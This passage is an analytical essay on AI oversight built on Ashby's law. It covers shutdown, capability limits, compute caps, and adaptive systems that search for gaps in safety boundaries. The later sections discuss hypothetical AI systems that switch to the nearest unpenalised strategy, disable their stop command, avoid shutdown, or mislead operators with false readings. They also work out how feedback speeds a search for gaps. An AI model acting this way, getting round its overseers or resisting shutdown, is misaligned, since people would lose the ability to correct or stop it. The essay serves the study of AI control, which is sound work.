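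The shutdown still cut the heat by more than 90% almost at once, and it began a successful recovery at the other eight reactors, where the operators still had power for cooling. Fukushima shows that a stop can fully deal with one part of a hazard without addressing another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had treated heat removal after shutdown as a separate safety issue since the 1980s. Its *Shutdown Decay Heat Removal Requirements* records that it resolved the issue by requiring an analysis of each plant. Control rods can stop almost any runaway reaction, but a plant's ability to cool its fuel depends on its own pumps, power supplies and surroundings.

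### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a failure leaves it in a safe state. A train's air brakes come on when the pressure in the brake pipe drops, so a burst pipe stops the train. A fail-operational system must keep working after a failure, because stopping would be dangerous. A nuclear reactor needs both, because its control rods must go into the core when something breaks and its cooling must keep running.

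Many systems need to keep operating only until they reach a safe state. Schorn (2021), in a thesis on automated vehicles, explains that some systems must keep working for a certain time after a single failure so that the car can hand over to a human driver or manoeuvre itself to safety. A car may need a minute to reach the hard shoulder, whereas an airliner over the ocean may be hours from a runway. Regulators therefore limit how far twin-engined airliners may fly from the nearest suitable airport, measured in minutes of flight on one engine.

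The safe state can also depend on where the system is and what has broken. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines the condition as a "stable, stopped" one that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss, and adds that its form depends heavily on the vehicle's operating setting. A stopped car is reasonably safe in a lay-by but very unsafe on a level crossing. Stopping a burning train in a tunnel is also dangerous, so on many modern trains the driver can override a passenger's emergency brake and continue into the open air.

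A proposal published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) would change J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, to distinguish the minimal risk condition that people expect a vehicle to reach from the one it can attain given its constraints. If a car's designers expect it to pull off the road, but a steering fault means that it can only brake in its lane, a safety case that assumes it can leave the road no longer applies. At Fukushima, the expected condition was cold shutdown, but the one attainable after the tsunami was much worse.

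A fail-operational system, which has to keep running after a fault, needs much of the regulatory variety that stopping was supposed to make unnecessary. An airliner flying to the nearest runway on one engine still needs a crew who can deal with weather, traffic and further faults. Backup equipment must do enough of the original's work for long enough, and must not fail for the same reason. The usual compromise is to keep a damaged system's essential functions running at reduced performance and drop the rest.

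### When people depend on the system

A system can lose its safe state when people come to rely on it, even if its design doesn't change. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A crashed computer is harmless by itself, but these crashes led airlines to cancel thousands of flights and hospitals to postpone operations. Many of the machines stayed down until somebody repaired them by hand.

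AI systems may follow the same path. Stopping a chatbot that helps people write letters does little harm. If AI systems come to run power grids, hospital supplies and payments, switching them all off could kill people. In Ashby's terms, the target would be the same, but the outcome table would have changed. The column for "stop" would contain catastrophes, so the regulator could no longer respond to every alarm by stopping the system. A system that could act on its own off switch would add another problem, but this one arises even if the system obeys every order to stop.

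Dependence also makes false alarms harder to accept. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm as a stop, and about 1% of the tripwire's alarms are real. Obeying an alarm then prevents, on average, about 100 times as much harm as it causes, so the operators should obey. If growing dependence makes a stop 1,000 times as harmful, the catastrophe is only ten times as harmful as the stop. The operators should then ignore any alarm with less than a 10% chance of being real, which includes all of these. When the catastrophe is human extinction, stopping may still be right, but somebody would have to order about a hundred deadly shutdowns for each one that was needed, and a government seems unlikely to order even two.

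One answer is to keep a fallback that can take over the essential work. A coarse target helps again here, because the fallback doesn't have to match the system it replaces. A hospital that loses its computers for a day has to give the right drugs to the right patients, but it can do the billing later. Even so, the staff must know how to work without the computers, and people forget skills they never use. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to replace most human labour, which would leave few people with the skills to fall back on.

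Operators can also shut down one region or function at a time while the others carry the load, and they can practise shutdowns. Even a false stop has some value as practice, because it tests both the switch and the fallback. Google's engineers have gone further with Chubby, an internal service that many of their other systems use. It failed so rarely that teams began to build products that couldn't run without it, so the engineers decided to take it down on purpose in any quarter when it had not failed enough by itself. This forces the other teams to find out early whether their products can survive an outage.

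## Capability limits

A capability limit removes some of the regulated system's possible actions in advance. Under Ashby's law, the regulator then needs fewer replies because there are fewer disturbances to answer. A wide target or a reply such as shutdown, which works against many disturbances, also reduces the number of replies needed, but leaves the number of disturbances unchanged. A capability limit also makes speed matter less, because nobody has to react in time to an action the system can't take.

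### Finding a constraint and imposing one

Ashby writes that a regulator that can't add responses or lower its standards has only one hope, which is to find a constraint in the disturbances. A first estimate of their variety usually treats the parts of a disturbance as independent, but closer study may show that some combinations never occur. Suppose a gardener worries about frost, heat, drought and flood. If these were independent, there would be 16 combinations. But frost never comes with heat, and drought never comes with flood, so only nine can occur. Ashby says that finding a constraint like this may convert "regulation impossible" to "regulation possible".

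We rely on constraints more than we notice. Ashby imagines a room where nobody could regulate anything because every variable affects every other. Turning a page there might dim the lights and change the speed of the clock.

A capability limit is an imposed constraint, like a roof the gardener puts over her plants to keep off the hail. The roof reduces the variety she has to deal with, but only as long as somebody maintains it, and maintaining it is itself a job of regulation. She also has less variety to deal with because frost and heat don't occur together, a constraint she discovers rather than imposes. That constraint needs no maintenance, so her only risk is being wrong about the weather.

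The management theorist Stafford Beer, who built a theory of organisations on Ashby's law, called reducing incoming variety "attenuation" and increasing the manager's own variety "amplification". The gain that Telukunta and colleagues want for human overseers is an example of amplification. Attenuation can reduce either what reaches the manager or what the managed system can do, and only the second is a capability limit. A monthly summary reduces what reaches a factory manager's desk, while the factory goes on doing everything it did before. Removing a machine reduces what the factory can do.

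### Twenty abilities

Suppose an AI system has twenty independent abilities and can use any subset of them in a given task. That makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, or 20 bits of variety. Removing eight abilities leaves 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, or 12 bits. If each combination needed its own response, the regulator would then need only 1/256 as many responses.

We can infer little about safety from this figure. A catastrophe might require abilities 1 and 2 together, for example designing a dangerous pathogen and ordering the materials to make it.

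| Abilities removed | Combinations left | Combinations that include both 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 | 262,144 |
| Eight of the other eighteen | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Only ability 1 | 524,288 | 0 |

Removing eight harmless abilities saves eight bits but leaves the fraction of dangerous combinations at a quarter, whereas removing ability 1 saves one bit and prevents the catastrophe.

When there are several routes to catastrophe, the designer has to block each one by removing at least one ability it requires. If one route requires abilities A and B, another A and C, and a third D and E, removing A and D blocks all three. This is the same kind of problem as the butler's, with abilities covering routes instead of drinks covering guests. It is easy to solve when the list of routes is short and complete, but a route missing from the list may stay open.

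The count also assumes that the abilities are independent. If a designer removes a system's email program but lets it write code and use the network, it can write another email program. Email then added nothing to what the system could bring about, so the true variety was below 20 bits from the start. Ashby's constraints usually help the regulator, but this one leads the regulator to overestimate how much it has removed. To prevent email, the designer would have to remove the ability to write code or use the network. General abilities like these are hard to give up because they can replace so many specific ones, and the system probably needs them for most of its useful work.

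### Inputs, access and function

Designers and governments can limit what goes into a system, what it can reach, or what it is for. Each kind of limit requires a different measurement.

| Limit | Example | What the regulator has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A cap on the computing power used for training | Chips, electricity and operations |
| Access | No internet connection, or a spending limit | Every channel through which the system can act |
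| Function | A system that only reads X-rays | What the system can and can't do |

Limits on access can require very little regulatory variety. An agent with a prepaid account holding £100, and no way to borrow, can't spend more than £100 however clever it is, so the regulator needs to understand the account but not the agent. A network connection is much harder to limit because it opens many channels at once, and AI systems have already escaped from environments that their developers believed were closed.

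A system's function is closest to what matters for safety, but it is the hardest to measure. A chess program that can output only legal chess moves is narrow by construction. A general model trained to discuss only X-rays may still have other abilities, so the regulator has to test for them, and a test that finds none may only mean that the tester used poor prompts.

Inputs such as computing power are the easiest to measure, and regulators can measure them before the system exists, but they are also the least directly related to the danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would rather limit capabilities directly. They limit computing power instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI system will be able to do before it is trained.

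### Compute thresholds in law and in draft treaties

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model.

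Neither law stops anyone from training a larger model. The thresholds decide which developers have extra duties, so they reduce the regulator's workload but don't limit what models can do. California's legislators acknowledged the risk of this approach in a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

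Several draft treaties propose caps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls its cap a "Compute Pause Button". *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares that cap with those proposed by Scher and colleagues, by Miotti and colleagues in *A Narrow Path*, and by Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | No training above | Licence or monitoring above |
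|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

The strictest cap is a thousand times lower than the loosest. Some developers had already exceeded it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), chose a low figure to allow for better algorithms. They add a lower cap of 10²³ on further training of existing models, since nobody can recall models already published.

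The proposal also limits how fast anyone can compute in private. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the assumed speed, 16 chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the main cap only very slowly.

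### Drift

A cap fixes the number of operations, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each one. If better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *g* each year, what takes *C*₀ operations today will take

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. A capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would then take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years, which is below even their own cap.

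The true factor is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that it is around ten, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. The published estimates he collected range from 1.1 to 300. Most depend on a few models whose training compute outsiders have to estimate, and none fully captures improvements in the later stages of training.

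*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at a factor of six. It combines many tests into one capability score, and assumes that the score rises by *k* for each unit of increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. If better methods add Δ*b* to the score each year at constant compute, then

$$g = e^{\Delta b / k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Separately, the families give factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50.

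MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, based on the smallest amount of compute that any model has needed to reach a given capability level. This is arguably the right measure for a cap, because a cap has to account for how little compute the most efficient latecomer needs to reach a dangerous capability.

| Yearly factor | Estimate | After three years, what took 10²⁵ operations takes |
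|---|---|---|
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10²² |
| 60 | MIRI | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

A cap would still slow progress. According to the figures in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models' scores have risen by about 0.55 a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, they would rise by about 0.3 a year. A perfectly enforced cap would therefore remove a little under half of the growth, although the share could be anywhere from about a tenth to four fifths given the uncertainty in the estimates.

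The table may exaggerate the drift, because it assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that they help large runs far more. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of progress might amount to only a factor of 20, or about 1.35 a year. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances have historically taken a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that remains true, a cap would slow the research that makes it less effective.

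That is the best reply to the drift objection, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiments on scale stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the strictest cap in the treaties. Ho also thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better data, including data that larger models produce. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to copy a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the compute. Developers can copy a large model this way only once it exists, so a cap protects better if it is in place before a dangerous model is built.

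### Compute spent after the first training run

Developers now get much of their progress from stages after initial training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. California's threshold counts such training. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, but neither California's threshold nor the EU's counts the compute this uses.

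*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra compute during inference could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. A model at the level of GPT-4 could probably not make good use of 100,000 times more compute, but developers are quickly raising the amount that models can use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on several kinds of test has also been falling, by a factor of five to ten a year.

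*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* (2026) is milder, concluding that they are useful for deciding which models to examine but can't be the whole regime. One possible fix is to set two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations for ordinary models and perhaps 10²⁴ for models trained to benefit from long thinking. The regulator would then have to know how a model was trained as well as how much compute the training used, which loses some of the simplicity that made compute thresholds attractive.

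### Lowering the threshold

Regulators can respond to drift by lowering the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's figures when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make it necessary, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the head of a technical body could change the caps immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a council approved it. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

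A lower threshold is harder to enforce because smaller data centres are harder to recognise from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten consider what an inspector could see at different sizes. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 MW and usually has cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. A program that searched satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size.

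At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, even these small sites could break the proposed caps:

| H100 chips | Sign visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant | 1 day | 12 days |
| 1,000 | Ordinary chillers | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive | 4 months | 3 years |

Satellite monitoring alone is therefore not enough to enforce a cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵. Inspectors would also have to track the chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten think is feasible for new ones because so few companies can make them. Chips already in use are harder to track. Researchers have traced nearly 16 million of about 20 million to an owner, and perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government were actively hiding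 it.

The number of sites to watch also grows as the threshold falls. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Some of the variety that the limit had removed therefore returns as more places for the regulator to inspect.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. Without such restrictions, they argue, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. A single discovery can also outpace any schedule of reductions. By one estimate, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and a list of permitted techniques. The regulator would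 then have to judge ideas as well as count chips, which takes far more understanding.

### For and against broad limits

The main argument for a broad cap is that it doesn't require a list of routes to catastrophe. In the twenty-abilities example, the designer had to know that abilities 1 and 2 were dangerous together. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training will produce a dangerous system, so they would stop well short of the likely range. They also want to stop early because once a dangerous system exists, governments must control its use as well as its training.

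A broad cap also prevents many outcomes that a coarse target would accept. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Under a cap, people who might have lived longer because of that progress would lose that chance. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up benefits, but think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would outweigh them. They would keep existing models in use and make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities that the technical body judges safe. Each exception recovers some of the benefits, but someone has to establish that the system is narrow, which is the measurement a compute cap was meant to avoid.

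Scher and colleagues concede that governments enforcing their plan could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This is a reason to prefer their plan to an unregulated race, but a narrower limit with less surveillance might avoid both dangers if it worked.

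Uneven adoption is the hardest problem, because a cap that binds nine developers out of ten leaves the tenth able to cause the same catastrophe. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The researchers propose pressuring countries outside the agreement with export controls and sanctions, and disrupting dangerous projects if those measures fail, but they admit that the political will doesn't yet exist. The chip supply chain gives the agreement's members some leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all of them. Until other countries can replace these companies, a government that refuses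 to sign will still depend on them for its most advanced hardware.

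## A system that searches for gaps in the boundary

A country that stays outside a treaty on computing power is an example of a gap, meaning a route to catastrophe that the boundary doesn't block. A gap may do little harm if nobody looks for it. The main objection to coarse targets is that an adaptive system, one that changes its behaviour in response to the regulator, will look for gaps and use them. The objection has five premises:

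1. The boundary leaves at least one route to catastrophe open.
2. The system searches among its options and doesn't act at random.
3. It has enough tries, and learns something useful from each.
4. Crossing the boundary serves its aims.
5. The regulator closes gaps more slowly than the system finds them.

If all five are true, the system will probably cross the boundary eventually. If overseers can make any one of them false, the argument no longer applies, at least to that system and boundary.

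In Ashby's game, the regulator R sees the disturbance before replying, so if R has an acceptable reply to every row of the table, it doesn't matter how cleverly D chooses. On the five-by-four table, for example, γ never gives *d*, whether D picks rows at random or deliberately. An adaptive system does more harm than a non-adaptive disturbance such as the weather only if there is a row that R can't answer, can't recognise in time or has left off the list.

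### Opponents in Ashby's theory

Ashby briefly discusses opponents at the end of his chapter on regulators that respond to errors. A predator and its prey alternate moves, and the outcome depends on the whole exchange, as in chess. He points out that his table of outcomes is identical to the pay-off matrix of game theory.

He also sketches a game with several players, each a regulator with its own goal. A player keeps its strategy if it is satisfied with its payoff, but changes it next time if the payoff falls below some critical value. Blocking a route lowers the payoff of whoever was using it, so it can start a search for a new strategy.

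From the player's side, the overseer is the disturbance. If a player has forty routes to its goal and the overseer can block only thirty, one at a time, the player has the requisite variety to reach its goal despite the overseer. To stop the player, the overseer needs a block that closes many routes at once, as the main valve did for gas leaks.

A search doesn't require intelligence. Ashby prefers to call trial and error "hunt and stick", and one of his examples is flypaper. Each fly wanders at random until it lands on the paper, and eventually no flies are left in the air. Developers who train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best are also searching, even if no version plans anything. If one version scores well because of a gap in the test, they may keep it.

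### How feedback speeds up a search

Suppose one route in a million is open, like the one combination that opens a six-digit padlock. Someone who tries 1,000 combinations at random has about a 0.1% chance of opening it. Going through them in order takes about 500,000 tries on average. But if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, 60 tries are enough, because there are six wheels with ten digits each. If the owner will answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the number is above 500,000, 20 questions are enough, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

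| What each try rules out | Tries needed to find one route in a million |
|---|---|
| One route | 500,000 on average |
| 1% of the remaining routes | 1,375 |
| 10% of the remaining routes | 132 |
| Half of the remaining routes | 20 |

Partial hints are common. Ashby describes the children's game "Hot or Cold?", in which a blindfolded child hunts for an object while another child tells him whether he is getting warmer. He still wanders somewhat at random, but he always finds the object. A padlock that doesn't click provides far less information. Trying one combination out of a million yields about 0.00002 bits on average, whereas a question that splits the possibilities in half yields one bit.

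The fraction of routes that a boundary blocks is therefore a poor measure of safety against an adaptive system. If 1,000 random disturbances arrive each year, a boundary that blocks all but one route in a million will fail about once in a thousand years. A well-informed search might find the gap in the same boundary in only 20 tries. Overseers can slow the search by revealing less, such as by refusing requests without giving reasons. But honest users need reasons, and a system can often observe how close an action came to working.

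### Nearest unblocked strategy

Similar strategies often have similar results, so a system that has found one route to its goal can look for another among similar strategies. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this problem under Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for it, *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If programmers penalise the option a system ranks highest, the system may switch to the most similar option that escapes the penalty.

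The page describes a hypothetical AI system built to make people happy. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving them heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, and after that a new drug that isn't on any list. Each time, the programmers widen the penalty, and the system behaves well until it becomes capable enough to think of another option. Eventually it is too capable for anyone to correct, and it considers altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

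Each patch achieves little because the system moves to its next-best option. Suppose it scores its top option 100, a slight variation 99, and one that people would welcome 60. If the programmers penalise the top option, the system picks the variation. To make it pick the option people would welcome, the programmers have to penalise everything that scores above 60, and the system finds more such options as it improves.

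According to Arbital, the problem is likely when a system searches for ways to achieve a goal, there are too many neighbouring options to check, and nobody has given the system an exact account of what is valuable. If we ban the centre square in noughts and crosses, we can check all nine squares, so no substitute can go unnoticed. Chess is too large to check, but a chess program can recognise a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning.

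A coarse target is easier to define exactly, because the overseers have to describe only catastrophe and not everything people value. For example, they can measure whether a reservoir is empty. If they set a minimum water level, they don't have to list every way of draining the reservoir, although they need time to act once the level falls. If they forbid particular pumps instead, somebody can use a different one. Gradual disempowerment is harder to define because nobody has an exact measure of human influence, so a rule about it is likely to have gaps of the kind Arbital describes.

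A commenter named Paul argues on the same page that sensible developers wouldn't build a system that maximises something subject to a list of exceptions, since such a design would fail for many other reasons. Someone replies that more promising designs may also turn out to search for the best option once somebody works out the details. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the people who patch today's chatbots know them well enough to write fairly general patches, and to judge when to fix the model instead. Both comments are reasons to doubt that the happiness machine story is typical, but they depend on developers still understanding their systems well, which may become harder as the systems improve.

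Arbital's remedy is to list what the system may do rather than what it may not. The regulator still needs only one response, refusal, for everything not on the list. Leaving a safe action off this list usually makes the system somewhat less useful, whereas leaving a dangerous action off a list of prohibitions could allow a catastrophe. But somebody has to check every permitted action, and the system can't use a good new idea until somebody approves it.

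Permitted actions can also be dangerous in combination. In an example from *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, one AI agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The company has a serious problem if information from the documents reaches the traders, but a rule that applies to one action at a time can't detect this. A list of 100 permitted actions contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so checking the actions one by one covers very little of what the system can do.

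### How small the gaps must be

A mathematical result about quantilizers relates the strength of a search to the size of the gaps that overseers can tolerate. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as an alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, such as the top 10%.

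Let *B*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only the top fraction *q* can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{B(a)}{q}$$

If harm is never negative, we can multiply both sides by the harm each action does and add up over all the actions:

$$\text{expected harm under } Q \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm under } B$$

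Picking from the top 10% therefore multiplies expected harm by at most ten, and picking from the top 1% multiplies it by at most 100. Expected harm can reach these limits. Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely actions is catastrophic and also has the highest score. A random choice picks it once in 1,000 times, a choice from the top 10% once in 100, and a choice from the top 1% once in ten. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action picks it every time.

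The same reasoning applies to a system that generates *N* random options and takes the best, since this makes any option at most *N* times as likely. If overseers will accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 per decision, the bound allows the following:

| Fraction the system picks from | Strength of selection | Largest safe share of catastrophes among ordinary actions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
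| Top 10% | 3.3 bits | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1% | 6.6 bits | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 10 bits | 1 in 1 million |
| Top millionth | 19.9 bits | 1 in 1 billion |

Each additional bit of selection halves the gap that overseers can tolerate. As *q* approaches zero, the tolerable gap does too. Some gaps will be harmless because the dangerous actions in them may not score well, but overseers can't rely on this without knowing more about the system's aims.

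*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy gives a better guarantee than quantilization if hidden harms can be arbitrarily large but hidden benefits are limited. If a strategy has any chance of choosing an action outside the base distribution, there is no limit to the harm it might do. This matters for systems that invent actions no person has tried, because nobody knows how dangerous those actions are.

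The guarantee depends on its assumptions. Carey shows that if hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either plain imitation or plain maximising has the better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* says that a quantilizer is useful only when a task requires doing just somewhat better than a person, and that people must reveal everything important either in the score or in their own behaviour. In a discussion published by Forethought, a proponent of a different approach calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

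Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple control tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise its points fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The mathematical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game, so the results are modest support for the method.

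Repeated decisions weaken the bound. If a system picks from the top 10% ten times in a row, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as before. A catastrophe that needs all ten steps could go from practically impossible to quite likely. If the harm from each decision adds to the total, the factor stays at ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that the harm from each decision is independent of the others, which is false for a plan whose steps are harmful only in combination.

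### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result about a model in which a robot's objective mentions only some of the *L* attributes of the world that people value. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute far enough means lowering another. The robot therefore has a reason to lower whatever the objective omits.

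One of their examples is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible result is five of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero and the system is told to maximise only revenue and engagement, it will end with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

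The loss is limited here because each omitted attribute stops at zero. The theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. Whatever level of value we name, continued optimisation will eventually take the world below it if three conditions hold:

- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of feasible states worth at least a given amount is compact, whatever the amount.
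- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.
- The robot pursues its objective as far as it can go.

Each condition suggests a way for overseers to prevent catastrophe. They could put a floor under every attribute that matters, without having to work out how much people value each one. This is the most attractive form of a coarse target. But one missing floor may be enough to cause a disaster, and the other floors can make the disaster worse. Suppose a system gains by taking 60 units of resources from six things that its objective doesn't mention. Without floors, it might take ten from each. If the overseers protect five of them, it may take all 60 from the sixth.

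Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot must leave unchanged every attribute its objective omits, so any gain on the objective is a real gain. They admit that this is difficult when nobody has a list of those attributes. In the second, people regularly update the objective or turn the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot could do unlimited damage between updates, because people do best to turn it off immediately. If the robot doesn't waste resources, people can choose an objective that works close to the present state and replace it before the robot has gone too far.

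This makes the robot's speed important. If the current objective works within ten units of the present state, and the robot changes the world by two units a day, people have five days to update the objective. If the robot becomes ten times faster, they have half a day. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require that the robot let people make the update, but their model doesn't explain why it would.

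### When the system can change the table

Ashby's theorem assumes a fixed outcome table, but a capable system may be able to change the table. Suppose R has two replies, "continue" and "stop", and the system disables the stop command. The two columns are now identical, so R effectively has one reply and D determines the outcome. Even a perfect check of the original table may not protect the engineers against this change.

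Chin and colleagues divide a control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. A broken stop command impairs intervention, but false readings or bad advice to the operators could make a working command just as useless. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI system gaining it. An attempt to avoid shutdown could therefore be catastrophic even if the system had no use for power.

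We can restore a fixed table by treating the whole exchange as one play of the game, as Ashby does with the predator and its prey. Attempts to disable the stop then become rows in the table. But such tables grow quickly. If D has ten possible moves in each of five rounds, R may have to respond to 111,110 different histories, even if its only replies are "continue" and "stop". Keeping the switch and its sensors out of the system's reach is usually more practical.

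Another approach is to give the system a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that can act immediately, turn itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to turn it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it has incomplete information about what that is.

For example, suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 3 to the person and a 40% chance of costing her 2. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0 on average. If the robot waits, and she knows which case it is, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Waiting is therefore better, and the robot has no reason to disable the switch. In general, if *u* is the action's value to her, the gain from waiting is

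$$E[\max(u, 0)] - \max(E[u], 0)$$

which is never negative when the person always decides correctly.

The incentive weakens if the person makes mistakes or the robot is confident. In this example, the robot should wait only if she decides wrongly less than about 31% of the time. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if she is wrong less than about 0.7% of the time. A confident robot will have little reason to let her decide, whether it has learned nearly everything about her preferences or is mistaken.

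Later work relaxes the other assumptions. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that programming errors in the robot's model of human preferences can remove its incentive to obey. He argues for systems that would obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot does. The best joint strategy can then include the robot avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational and the robot shares her aims, because the robot may know an action is good when she can't tell.

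These criticisms don't refute the original result, but they show how much it assumes. It applies best to a system that already shares most of our aims and knows less about them than we do. A system with very different aims gains nothing from our judgement, so its overseers need a switch that works even if the system has no reason to respect it.

### Closing the routes

Overseers can weaken the first premise by putting the boundary at a point that every route must pass through. Suppose there are 100 routes to a catastrophe and the overseers block each one with a 99% chance of success. If the blocks are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 37%. If every route passes through one point, one block of the same quality there has a 99% chance of stopping them all. It also needs less regulatory variety, since its designer doesn't have to prepare a separate response for each route.

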